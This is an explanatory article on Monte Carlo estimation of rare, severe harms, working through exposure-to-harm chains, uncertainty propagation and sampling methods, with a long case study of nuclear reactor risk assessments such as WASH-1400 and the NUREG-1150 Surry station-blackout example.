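# Monte Carlo estimates of rare, severe harms: how uncertainty passes from exposure to harm

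## How a chain of uncertain stages becomes one probability

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the probability of a rare, severe harm when there are few or no past cases to count. Traffic deaths happen often enough for a country to calculate its yearly rate from its records, but most reactors have never melted down and no known asteroid has struck a city. Analysts therefore split the path to the disaster into stages and give each stage an uncertain probability or quantity. A computer then simulates the whole path many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain input from a distribution the analyst has chosen. Together, the runs produce a distribution of answers.

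Analysts have used Monte Carlo estimation for nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, contaminated meat and asteroid impacts, and in recent years for severe harm from AI. The most important result is usually a tail estimate, the probability of an extreme outcome that has rarely or never been observed. The estimate depends heavily on how uncertainty passes from one stage to the next, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

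### The chain and its formula

An exposure-to-harm chain is a sequence of stages leading from an exposure or triggering event to a harm, each stage conditional on the ones before it. Take an invented industry that pumps a toxic liquid from lorries into tanks, a million times a year. Each transfer is one exposure. For people outside the fence to come to harm, the hose must leak, the shut-off valve must then fail to close, and the vapour must then drift over the fence before it thins out. When all of that happens, ten people are injured on average. The expected number of injuries in a year is

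Expected harm = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × S

where N is the number of exposures (a million), p₁ is the probability of a leak in one transfer, p₂ the probability that the valve fails given a leak, p₃ the probability that vapour crosses the fence given both, and S the average severity given that harm occurs (ten injuries).

The word "given" matters because the valve may close almost every time in a routine test but much less often with corrosive liquid running through it. The probability p₂ applies to the second case. As long as each probability is conditional in this way, the product is exact by the ordinary rules of probability, even if leaks and valve failures are not independent.

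Reactor engineers use the same formula, but with a rate as the first factor. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list accident sequences and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a primer for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power, by the probability that a component such as the emergency diesel generator fails on demand. If the initiating events occur at random at a constant rate, and the component fails with the same probability at every demand, the accident sequence also occurs at random, at a rate equal to the product. A model of one plant can contain thousands or even millions of such sequences, and their frequencies add up to the total.

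### Chance and ignorance

Nobody knows the three probabilities in the example exactly. Suppose the analyst thinks each one is as likely to be above 1% as below it, and has a one in twenty chance of exceeding 5%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of a fixed quantity and can be reduced with more data. Variability, also called aleatory uncertainty, comes from real differences between cases or from chance. It would remain even if the analyst knew all three probabilities exactly, and there would still be two accidents in some years and none in others.

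Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. They treat the number of times it will fail in a series of repeatable trials as aleatory, because it is a matter of chance, and its underlying failure rate as epistemic, because it is a single unknown value. They concede that the analyst has to decide which quantities the model treats as random and which as fixed but unknown. This can take considerable effort in unfamiliar problems.

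Confusing the two leads to wrong answers, because all the transfers share the same ignorance while chance affects each one separately. If the uncertainties about the three probabilities above are independent, they give an average of 4.2 accidents per million transfers, as calculated below. If the analyst *knew* that the rate was 4.2 per million, the chance of at least one accident in a million transfers would be 1 − e^(−4.2), or about 98%. But the analyst doesn't know the rate, and it may well be far lower for every transfer in the industry. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance of at least one accident is only about 60%. The expected number of accidents is the same in both cases, so a regulator who wants to know the chance of an accident-free year needs to know which case applies.

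A two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation separates chance from ignorance by using two nested loops, with epistemic uncertainty in the outer loop and variability in the inner one. The steps below apply it to the transfers.

1. Draw one value for each stage probability from the analyst's distributions, say 0.6%, 2% and 1.5%. Their product is 1.8 in a million. Hold these values fixed.
2. Simulate one year of a million transfers with them. Chance decides for each transfer whether the hose leaks, whether the valve then fails and whether the vapour then crosses the fence, and, if so, how many people are injured.
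3. Repeat step 2 many times with the same three values. This is the inner loop, and its result is a distribution of yearly injuries for one possible state of the world. With the values above, about 83% of the simulated years contain at least one accident.
4. Go back to step 1, draw three new values, and run the inner loop again. This is the outer loop.
5. Lay the resulting distributions over one another. The spread within each shows chance, and the spread between them shows ignorance.

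Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, describe the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The analysts drew 300 sets of values for the quantities they were unsure of. For each set, they simulated 10,000 possible futures of the site, in which people drilled into the repository at random moments over 10,000 years. This produced 300 curves, each giving the probability that releases exceed any chosen size. In a rank regression on the same runs, one uncertain input accounted for 40% of the variation in the expected release, and nine inputs together accounted for 73%. *The mc2d package*, by Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, documents tools for two-dimensional simulation in the statistical language R, so analysts no longer have to program the loops themselves.

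### From three medians to one mean

To carry the uncertainty through the chain, the analyst has to choose a probability distribution for each stage, usually the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal is symmetrical in ratios, so if the 95th percentile is five times the median, the 5th percentile is a fifth of it. Each stage probability in the example therefore has a 5th percentile of 0.2%, a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 5%. One reason for using the lognormal, besides convenience, is that multiplying many random quantities tends to produce a lognormal shape. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), a guide to assessing contaminated sites, makes this point and adds that distributions of risk are generally lognormal because the basic risk equation is a multiplication.

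The width of a lognormal is the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ. On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so here σ = ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.978. The mean follows from a standard formula:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For one stage, that gives a mean of 1% × e^0.479, or 1.6%. The mean exceeds the median because multiplying the median by a given factor moves it further than dividing by the same factor. One fifth of the median is 0.2%, which is 0.8 percentage points below it, while five times the median is 5%, which is four points above it. The average of those two values is 2.6%.

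The overall probability is the product of the three stages' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the median of the product is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, in both cases that follow.

In the first case the three uncertainties are independent, so an analyst who has underrated hoses is no more likely to have underrated valves. The variances of the logarithms then add, so σ² is 3 × 0.957 = 2.87 and σ is 1.69. The mean is one in a million times e^1.436, or 4.2 in a million. Cubing the single-stage mean of 1.6% gives the same figure. The 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 1.69), or about 16, times the median, and the 5th percentile is about one-sixteenth of the median.

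In the second case the uncertainties are fully dependent. Whatever makes the true leak probability higher than the analyst's guess makes the other two probabilities higher in the same proportion, so the product is the cube of one uncertain number. The standard deviations now add, and σ becomes 2.94. The mean is one in a million times e^4.31, or 74 in a million, and the 95th percentile is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the median.

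| | Median | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 1% | 1.6% | 0.2% to 5% | 69th |
| Product, independent uncertainties | 1 in a million | 4.2 in a million | 0.06 to 16 in a million | 80th |
| Product, fully dependent uncertainties | 1 in a million | 74 in a million | 0.008 to 125 in a million | 93rd |

(A lognormal has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Cutting each stage off at 1 lowers the last mean only from 74 to about 73 in a million. With wider uncertainties the flaw would matter, and a distribution with fixed ends would serve better; EPA lists the beta distribution for fractions that must lie between 0 and 100%.)

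Multiplying the stages has widened the range from a factor of 25 between the ends for one stage to about 260 for the independent product and more than 15,000 for the dependent one. Adding has the opposite effect. Siu and colleagues point out that the frequency of a single accident scenario may be uncertain by several powers of ten, while the total for a plant, a sum over many scenarios, has a much smaller spread.

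### What each number is for

The mean and median differ for reactors as well as for the invented lorries. Siu and colleagues consider a reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. They give it a lognormal distribution with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and lies at the 76th percentile, so the analyst believes the true frequency is probably well below the mean. The mode, the single most likely value, is only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. All three values describe the same state of knowledge, but the mean is nearly twenty times the mode.

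Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the mean has no everyday intuitive meaning, but they defend its use in regulation because it is clearly defined and easy to compute and compare with a limit. It also takes some account of the whole distribution, unlike the median, which does not change when values in the upper tail increase. NRC staff considered judging plants by two numbers, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, before settling on the mean alone.

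The argument for the mean is stronger if the question is about expected harm. Given what the analyst knows and does not know, the probability that the next transfer injures someone is the mean of the product. The mean is also the figure to multiply by N and S. A million transfers bring 42 expected injuries in the independent case and 740 in the fully dependent case. Multiplying the three medians gives 10, which is too low by a factor of 4 in the first case and 74 in the second.

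The median instead suits someone who wants the rate that the true accident rate is equally likely to be above or below, which here is one in a million. The 95th percentile suits someone who wants to know how high the rate could plausibly be, since the analyst sees only a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. Disputes over AI risk estimates are partly about which of these numbers to report as the headline figure.

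The mean, however, depends heavily on the part of the distribution that the analyst knows least about. The worst 5% of the distribution supplies about half of the mean in the independent case and about 90% in the fully dependent case. As a rule of thumb, EPA says that data establish the centre of a distribution with more confidence than its extremes, and a sample is unlikely to contain the true minimum and maximum. Few experts could justify or refute moving the 95th percentile of each stage from 5% to 8%, but that change raises the independent mean from 4.2 to about 11 in a million while leaving the median of the product unchanged.

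### When the stages share the same ignorance

The jump from 4.2 to 74 in a million came from no change at all in what the analyst believes about any single stage. For two uncertain probabilities the reason fits on one line:

mean of (p₁ × p₂) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂

The covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together, and then the product of the means is too low.

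This dependence lies in the analyst's knowledge. The same optimistic expert may have supplied all three figures, or all three may come from one set of maintenance records in which staff left out half the failures. It is easy to confuse with a physical link between events, such as an earthquake that splits the hose and jams the valve in the same second. A physical link belongs in p₂, the probability that the valve fails given a leak. In a reactor model, dozens of valves of one make may share one estimated failure rate, and if that estimate is too low for one of them, it is too low for all. PRA practitioners call this state-of-knowledge correlation. In its 2017 guidance on uncertainty, the NRC tells plant operators to include its effect in the calculation or justify treating it as negligible.

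Most real cases fall between independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of logarithms in the example has the same correlation ρ, the mean in millionths is e^(1.436 × (1 + 2ρ)). A correlation of zero gives 4.2 and a correlation of 1 gives 74, as before. A correlation of one half, which is plausible for three judgments from one person, gives 18.

Often ρ is unknown. One response is probability bounds analysis, which finds the lowest and highest results possible under *any* dependence, given what the analyst believes about each stage. In the example, an analyst who knows the three distributions but not how they depend on each other can say only that the mean lies between 1 and 74 in a million. These bounds are exact. The mean reaches the upper bound under full dependence and the lower bound when each pair has a correlation of −½, because every overestimate is then offset by underestimates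 elsewhere and the product stays constant. Full dependence does not maximize every statistic, though. Pairing very high values of one stage with moderately high values of another can push the 95th percentile of the product above its fully dependent value.

The bounds are far wider if the unknown dependence is between the events themselves. Suppose the analyst knows only that hoses leak in 1% of transfers, valves fail in 1%, and the wind is unfavorable in 1%, and has no conditional probabilities. If the events are independent, all three coincide in one transfer in a million. If they always occur together, they coincide in one transfer in a hundred, and if any two exclude each other, all three never coincide. The probability of all three could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1%. Most of the value of a chain analysis comes from finding the conditional probabilities, which narrow this range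 enough to make it usable.

### Running the simulation longer

A simulation draws a finite number of samples, which adds a sampling error separate from the uncertainties above. Buying more computing time allows more samples, which can make this error negligible.

The crudest method simulates transfers one by one, with all three probabilities at 1%, and counts the accidents. A million runs produce one accident on average, and about 37% of the time they produce none. For an event of probability p, n runs give an expected count of np with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 accidents, which takes about 100 million runs. Helton and Davis list the amount of computation needed to estimate probabilities very close to zero as one of the main drawbacks of Monte Carlo methods.

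If the analyst only wants the mean of the product, the simplest way around this is to have the computer draw the three probabilities and multiply them, without simulating individual accidents. In the independent case, the standard deviation of the product is about four times its mean, so about 1,700 draws are enough for a 10% error.

When the events themselves must be simulated because the physics of each stage is too complicated for a formula, importance sampling helps. The computer samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights the results to recover the true probability. If each of the three stages is made to go wrong half the time instead of 1% of the time, one run in eight ends in an accident. Each accident is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, and an eighth of that is one in a million, the correct probability. The relative error falls to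 10% after about 700 runs, compared with 100 million without importance sampling. The analyst must know which factors to make more common. A simulation that makes leaks and valve failures common but leaves alone a fourth factor that matters just as much can give a stable estimate that is badly wrong. Helton and Davis use the term "importance sampling" for a closely related method, stratified sampling, in which the analyst divides the possibilities into classes of known probability and draws a set number of samples from each, so that unlikely but severe classes are always included. They remark that the event trees of large risk studies, diagrams that branch at each success or failure, serve this purpose.

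Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of draws evenly across each input's distribution. For 100 passes of the outer loop, the computer cuts the distribution of each stage probability into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the 100 leak values, 100 valve values and 100 drift values at random into 100 triples, using each value once. Each stage therefore contributes one value from its top 1%, whereas ordinary random sampling of the same size misses that slice more than a third of the time. Helton and Davis cite a proof that, when the result rises or falls steadily with each input, as a product of probabilities does, the method estimates the mean with no more sampling variance than random sampling, and usually with less. The method is useful when each pass takes a lot of computing time, and the NRC's 1990 study of five reactors used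 it for the outer loop. When a model runs in a fraction of a second, Helton and Davis say, the choice of method makes little difference.

Latin hypercube sampling does not solve the problem of sampling the far tail. It guarantees that each stage takes a high value in some draw, but not that all three are high in the same draw, and such draws contribute much of the mean. If the uncertainties are independent, all three fall in their top 5% only once in 8,000 draws on average. Helton and Davis acknowledge that stratified sampling, or analytic methods that target the tail directly, may be better for estimating extreme percentiles.

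None of this improves the inputs. With 100 million runs, the independent mean can be estimated as 4.20 in a million with hardly any sampling error, but the 5th to 95th percentile range is still 0.06 to 16 in a million. If the true median for leaks is 3% and the analyst entered 1%, the answer is wrong by a factor of three. If tanks can also burst and the analyst left that out, no run will include a burst tank. Helton and Davis reject objections to Monte Carlo analysis itself, since it is only a way of carrying out a numerical integration. They write that one may have reasons to question the model or the distributions, but that these are no reasons to question the procedure. Even so, a sound procedure doesn't make the distributions trustworthy. When the analyst cannot decide between two models, EPA advises running a separate simulation with each. It warns against giving the models made-up probabilities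 and combining them in one run, because the resulting single curve would hide the disagreement between them.

Observation narrows the range. Siu and colleagues compare two records of equipment failures with the same ratio of failures to years of service, one ten times as long as the other, and the longer record gives a much narrower distribution for the failure rate. In the example, suppose inspectors watch enough transfers to fix the leak probability at exactly 1%. If the uncertainties are independent, the mean for the whole chain falls from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, and the 95th percentile from 16 to about 10. The improvement is modest because the other two stages are as uncertain as before. If the uncertainties are fully dependent, the same inspection removes all of them, because an analyst whose guess was right for hoses was also right for valves and vapour. The mean then drops from 74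 in a million to one in a million.

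## Nuclear reactors: from equipment failure to deaths outside the plant

Reactor engineers divide the path from a failed pump to deaths outside the plant into three levels. A Level 1 analysis stops at damage to the fuel, a Level 2 analysis at radioactive material leaving the plant, and a Level 3 analysis at harm to people. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general approach in 1967. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first comprehensive application of it to nuclear power plants.

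WASH-1400 relied on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and follows the safety systems in the order they have to respond. It forks at each system, with one branch for success and one for failure, and every complete path through it is an accident sequence. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and operator errors that could have caused it. A computer combines the two and lists the sets of individual failures, called cut sets, that lead to core damage.

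Before WASH-1400, designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study showed, as Siu and colleagues recount, that a small break could contribute more to the total risk. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backup components at once. It put the rate of serious core accidents in a fleet of 100 reactors at about 5 × 10⁻³ a year, or one in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). That figure included no estimate for earthquakes, or for fires and floods inside the plant. The final report only briefly analyzed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and engineers developed detailed fire models afterwards.

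The successor study, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covers five American plants: Surry, Peach Bottom, Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. The agency published a draft in 1987, then substantially changed the analysis and the report in response to comments. A second draft in 1989 went through two more peer reviews before the final version. One appendix, *An Example Risk Calculation*, follows a single accident at Surry, a two-reactor plant in Virginia, from equipment failure to deaths outside the plant.

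### From a power failure to an uncovered core

The accident is a station blackout, in which a reactor loses both its outside power and its emergency supply. The analysts ran the Surry model 200 times, each time with a different set of values for the uncertain quantities, drawn by Latin hypercube sampling. The example uses the run they call Observation 4, which gave the median risk of early deaths.

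Surry has three emergency diesel generators. Diesel 1 serves Unit 1, diesel 2 serves Unit 2, and diesel 3 can serve either. In the example, outside power fails and Unit 1 shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat. Diesels 1 and 3 do not start, and diesel 2 supplies Unit 2, so Unit 1's electric pumps have no power. One steam-driven pump still feeds cooling water from a 100,000-gallon tank, but a relief valve on the steam side sticks open and the tank runs dry in about an hour. A backup tank holds another 300,000 gallons, but the operators fail to open the hand-operated valve needed to use it. The remaining water boils away until the top of the fuel is uncovered.

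| Event in the cut set | Value in Observation 4 | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power (per year) | 0.0994 | 0.077 |
| Diesel 1 fails to start | 0.0133 | 0.022 |
| Diesel 2 starts and serves Unit 2 | 0.966 | 0.97 |
| Diesel 3 fails to start | 0.0133 | 0.022 |
| Outside power still off after an hour | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| No diesel repaired within an hour | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relief valves on the reactor side close again | 0.973 | 0.973 |
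| Relief valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 | 0.27 |
| Operators fail to open the backup tank | 0.0762 | 0.065 |

The nine values for Observation 4 multiply to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. The product of the nine means is about seven times as large, mostly because Observation 4 happens to have a low value for the sticking steam valve. Three of the rows have the same value in both columns because the analysts held those values fixed. An earlier run had shown that uncertainty about them hardly affected the uncertainty in core damage frequency.

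The two diesels that fail have the same failure probability because the analysts drew a single value for the uncertain failure rate they share. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation described earlier. The analysts gave the rate a lognormal distribution with an error factor of three, meaning that the 95th percentile is three times the median. The mean of the squared probability is then about 1.56 times the square of the mean probability. Drawing the two values separately would have understated the average frequency of a double failure by more than a third.

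The rate comes from Surry's records for 1980 to 1988, which contain 484 attempts to start a diesel and 19 failures. The analysts disregarded eight of the failures because they happened during maintenance. If they had kept all 19, the failure rate would have been 3.9% instead of about 2%, and the chance of losing two diesels together would have been about three times as high. The lognormal is wide enough to include 3.9%, but its centre depends on which events the analysts counted as failures.

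This cut set is the most frequent of 216 that make up one accident sequence. In Observation 4, the frequencies of all 216 add up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. The analysts combined that sequence with two others that leave the plant in much the same condition. The group's total frequency is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year in Observation 4, but the average over all 200 observations is ten times as high, at 4.8 × 10⁻⁶.

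### From an uncovered core to a failed containment

From this point the analysis concerns molten fuel, steam and hydrogen inside the containment, the concrete building around the reactor. The analysts used a second event tree with 71 questions, in which the probabilities at each question can depend on earlier answers. The tree starts from an uncovered core, so its results are probabilities conditional on the core being uncovered.

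In Observation 4, the seals of the main coolant pumps overheat and leak, which lowers the pressure in the reactor. In 61.4% of cases, power returns before the steel reactor vessel has failed, and the vessel then probably survives. The worked example follows the other 38.6% in order to trace a more severe accident, in which the vessel fails and molten fuel sprays into the containment.

The containment holds if it can withstand the pressure inside. That pressure was 26 pounds per square inch (psi) before the vessel failed, and the failure adds 56.8, for a total of 82.8 psi. The containment in this observation can withstand 163.1 psi, so it survives. Power then comes back and the water sprays start. The sprays condense the steam that had kept the hydrogen from burning, the hydrogen ignites, and the pressure reaches 100.2 psi, which the containment also survives. Finally, the molten core erodes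 through the ten-foot concrete floor, which the analysts had given a probability of only 5%. The example follows this branch because the later stages would be of little interest if the containment stayed intact.

This path is improbable almost entirely because of four steps: no early return of power (0.386), no relief valve stuck open on the reactor side (0.947), a later return of power (0.927) and melting through the floor (0.05). Their product is 0.017, the conditional probability the NRC reports for the outcome. The most likely outcome in Observation 4, with a probability of 0.55, is that power returns in time and neither the vessel nor the containment fails.

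Multiplying 0.017 by the frequency of the damaged state gives 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ per reactor-year. A slower kind of blackout, which the example does not follow, can lead to the same outcome. It is less likely to do so once it has begun, but it begins much more often in this observation, and it adds 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, three quarters of the total of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸.

### From molten fuel to deaths

The next stage estimates how much radioactive material reaches the open air. A detailed simulation of every case would have taken too long, so the analysts used a small program that multiplies a few factors. For the iodine that leaves the fuel before the vessel fails, the calculation in Observation 4 is

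Early iodine release = 0.98 × 0.86 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 34 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the core's iodine

Here 0.98 is the fraction that escapes from the fuel into the vessel, and 0.86 is the fraction of this that reaches the containment. Only about a millionth is still airborne when the floor gives way more than a day later, and the sprays reduce that by another factor of 34.

Yet the total iodine release in this accident is 0.44% of the core's inventory, more than 100,000 times the early part. Almost all of it comes from another term, for iodine that dissolves in water inside the building and later turns into gas. There was little evidence for this term. The expert panel had considered it only for boiling-water reactors, and Surry's are pressurized-water reactors, so the analysts reused a distribution from the 1987 draft. They also assumed that the wet soil under the plant would trap none of the gas, which they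 acknowledged may overstate the risk. They defended the shortcut by pointing to accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment. At Surry, these are twice as likely as accidents that end in a melted floor without a bypass, and they release more than ten times as much iodine.

The 200 observations produced 18,591 different releases, too many for a separate calculation of the health effects of each. The analysts sorted them into 52 groups by their potential to harm people. For each group they calculated the early deaths and the later cancer deaths, with the weather as a source of chance. The risk in one observation is then a sum over the groups:

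Expected deaths per reactor-year = f₁ × C₁ + f₂ × C₂ + … + f₅₂ × C₅₂

where f is the frequency of a group in that observation and C the expected number of deaths it causes, averaged over the weather. Each observation also gives a curve of how often the deaths exceed any chosen number. The 200 curves are the outer loop of a two-dimensional simulation.

The C values stay fixed while the frequencies change from one observation to the next. The resampling covered only accident frequency, accident progression and releases. If a given dose of radiation causes twice as many cancers as the analysts assumed, all 200 estimates of cancer deaths would be too low by half, and the spread between them would not reflect the error.

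### What one observation holds fixed

The fixed values in an observation range from the yearly rate of power failures to the strength of the concrete. Some are a plain yes or no, such as whether the pump seals fail. The experts' pooled probability of failure was 71%, so the analysts made the seals fail with certainty in 142 of the 200 observations and hold with certainty in the other 58, rather than entering 0.71 in every run. This treats the 71% as ignorance about whether seals of this design can survive such heat.

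The analysts handled the relief valves on the reactor side differently. Once the core starts to melt, these valves have to pass gas far hotter than they were designed for, and there were no data on how they would behave. The analysts therefore drew the *probability* of sticking uniformly between 0 and 1. In Observation 4 it was 0.0528, and the accident splits into two branches within that one run. If they had treated the seals this way, with a probability of 0.71 in every run, the average risk would have stayed about the same, but the spread between observations would have been narrower. The final range therefore depends partly on which uncertainties the analysts chose to treat as gaps in knowledge.

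With only 200 observations, some combinations of settings are rare. Observation 4 combines failed seals (71% of observations), intermediate pressure in the vessel (a third), ejection of the fuel under pressure (60%) and a large hole in the vessel (10%). If the sampling combined these settings at random, about three of the 200 observations would contain all four.

In a few places the analysts deliberately correlated values. They sorted the radioactive substances into nine classes, from inert gases to cerium, and used one random number for all nine whenever they sampled a release factor. In Observation 4, the number for escape from the fuel is 0.828, so each class takes the value at the 82.8th percentile of its own distribution. The releases of all nine classes therefore tend to be high or low together, which widens the range of the total release.

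### What the experts were asked

Analysts could estimate the failure rate of a diesel generator from records, but they had few measurements of what happens when a core melts. For the most important issues, the NRC convened panels of specialists, collected a probability distribution from each member, and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

The panel on pump seals had three members, from the manufacturer Westinghouse, the NRC and Atomic Energy of Canada. American plants with Westinghouse reactors had lost seal cooling six times, always for less than an hour, and no seal had failed as a result. Laboratory tests showed that the rubber rings in the seals could degrade under heat, but not how fast they would degrade in an accident. The three experts agreed on a single event tree for one pump, and each filled in his own probabilities. Two of them thought the first ring was virtually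 certain to fail within one and a half to two hours. The third put the chance at no more than 15%, because he expected the rings to degrade slowly and the operators to have lowered the pressure by then. The pooled figure of 71% is an average of the three experts' estimates.

Four structural engineers disagreed as sharply about the pressure at which Surry's containment would fail. It was designed for 45 psi above the outside air. Two of the engineers saw little or no chance of failure at 120 psi, one gave 120 psi as his median failure pressure, and one considered failure almost certain by then. The average of their probabilities at that pressure is a little under 40%, which none of them had proposed. Averaging in effect gives each expert a one in four chance of being right, and it preserves their disagreement as a wide distribution. Observation 4 has an unusually strong containment, at the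 93rd percentile, but this made no difference when the vessel failed because the pressure then was below the lowest value at which any of the four thought the containment could fail.

Averaging experts' estimates helps less when they all rely on the same source. Four specialists estimated how much the pressure would rise when the vessel fails, and each supplied 64 distributions for different conditions. All four drew on results from one computer program, CONTAIN. One specialist chose it because no other program modelled how scattered molten fuel heats the air. If CONTAIN modelled that process incorrectly, averaging the four estimates would do little to reduce the error.

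The panels' answers also had to be made consistent with each other. The pressure specialists had defined a "high" ejection of molten fuel as more than half the core, but a separate panel then concluded that the ejected fraction would exceed one half only about 11% of the time and could not exceed 60%. To avoid putting 89% of the runs into a single "low" category, the analysts created three new ranges and averaged the pressure specialists' answers to get the pressures for two of them. They checked this with one member of the pressure panel. The other members had given their distributions for different questions from the ones the model finally used.

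### The estimates against the record

Reactors worldwide had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by the early 2010s. At WASH-1400's rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents was 0.75. The usual count is three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been correct for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

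WASH-1400 was an American study, though, and it did not quantify the kind of flood that struck Fukushima. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that many reactor-years was about 17%, so the American record alone gives little reason to reject the estimate.

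The worldwide count of reactor accidents depends on how the analyst defines an accident, and on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima after one tsunami count as one accident or three. After the disaster, Cochran (2011, 2012), Kaiser (2012), Gallucci (2012), and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) divided the number of accidents by years of reactor operation. Siu and colleagues traced which events most of them had counted.

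| Author | What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one event | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors, the only accidents with the top severity rating | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴, adjusted to 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2012 | The four above, Three Mile Island and Fermi 1 | 6 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
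| Cochran, 2011 | The six above and five more, including early experimental and gas-cooled reactors | 11 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2011 | Fukushima only, against boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 3 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The last row is high because it counts three accidents in only 1,900 reactor-years. Gallucci's estimate for inland American plants, 1 × 10⁻⁴, is the lowest of the group. The estimates differ by a factor of 20, although they are based on almost the same history. Counting Fukushima as three independent accidents is hard to defend when estimating how often accidents begin, because the reactors were on the same site and were hit by the same tsunami. It makes more sense when estimating how many cores will melt.

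The operators' estimates are mostly lower. Siu and colleagues collected estimates, most from 2008 or later, for 61 American reactors. These include fires, floods and earthquakes, and range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. For the whole American fleet, that implies about 5 × 10⁻³ core damage accidents a year, or a 5% chance of at least one in ten years. The total equals WASH-1400's, but Siu and colleagues consider the match largely a coincidence, since the older figure omitted whole categories of hazard. Studies from the mid-1990s had implied a chance of about 10% in ten years. Siu and colleagues attribute the decline both to changes in the plants and to better modelling, so part of it reflects revised estimates rather than safer plants.

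### Whether reactors can be pooled

Siu and colleagues object mainly that dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes the reactors are exchangeable, meaning alike enough for their records to be pooled. They consider this false because risk depends on details of each plant, such as the number of diesel generators or the height of the site above the sea, and because plants change over time. Risk estimates within the United States alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. NRC staff raised the same objection during the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, when a member of the public asked for an accident rate based on direct experience.

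The objection is sound against applying the world average to Davis-Besse, but weaker against the average itself. Even if every reactor has its own accident rate, dividing the number of accidents by the reactor-years still estimates the average of those rates over the period observed. The analyst needs to assume exchangeability only to go from that average to one plant or to the coming decade. A fair test would compare the historical count with estimates for the same reactors in the same years, but the 61 American figures cover a different fleet in a later period. Much of the evidence that American plants differ so widely also comes from the same kind of model that the count is being used to check.

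Siu and colleagues still see some value in the count. They write that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate, together with knowledge of how the accidents happened, should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. They also warn that published uncertainty ranges usually cover only uncertainty in the input values. In studies from the 1980s, the 95th percentile was typically about ten times the 5th or more, and that range excluded errors in the models and accidents left out of the analyses. Averaging over 61 plants does not remove an omission that all 61 analyses share. A French study revealed one such omission around 1990, when it found that a shut-down reactor can, under some conditions, have a core damage frequency comparable to that of a reactor at full power.

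The estimates have held up better for earlier steps in the chain, where failures are common enough to count. The NRC compared the component failure rates used in NUREG-1150 and later studies with operating experience and found them generally consistent, partly because the rates were derived from such experience. Estimates for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with the record for four of the five types examined, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. Early analysts' guesses at the frequency of initiating events turned out to be too high. There is therefore no sign of a general bias toward low numbers in the parts of the model that have been checked. Any such bias would have to come from how the parts are combined or from what the model leaves out.

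### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, locate a bias in the combination. The standard method multiplies the rate of initiating events by the long-run fraction of time for which the plant's protections are unavailable. This is correct only if initiating events are no more frequent when the protections are down than at other times. In general,

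core damage frequency = average rate × average unavailability + covariance of rate and unavailability

where all three terms are long-run averages. Suppose that initiating events occur once in ten years on average and that the protections are unavailable 1% of the time. The simple product is one core damage accident in 1,000 years. If initiating events are three times as frequent while the protections are down, perhaps because crews are working on the equipment, the true figure is one in about 340 years.

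The formula resembles the earlier one for uncertain stage probabilities, but the dependence here is physical. The standard method breaks down when the arrival of the next initiating event depends on the state of the protections. It can still handle an earthquake that cuts the power and wrecks the diesel generators, as long as the failure probability is conditional on the earthquake.

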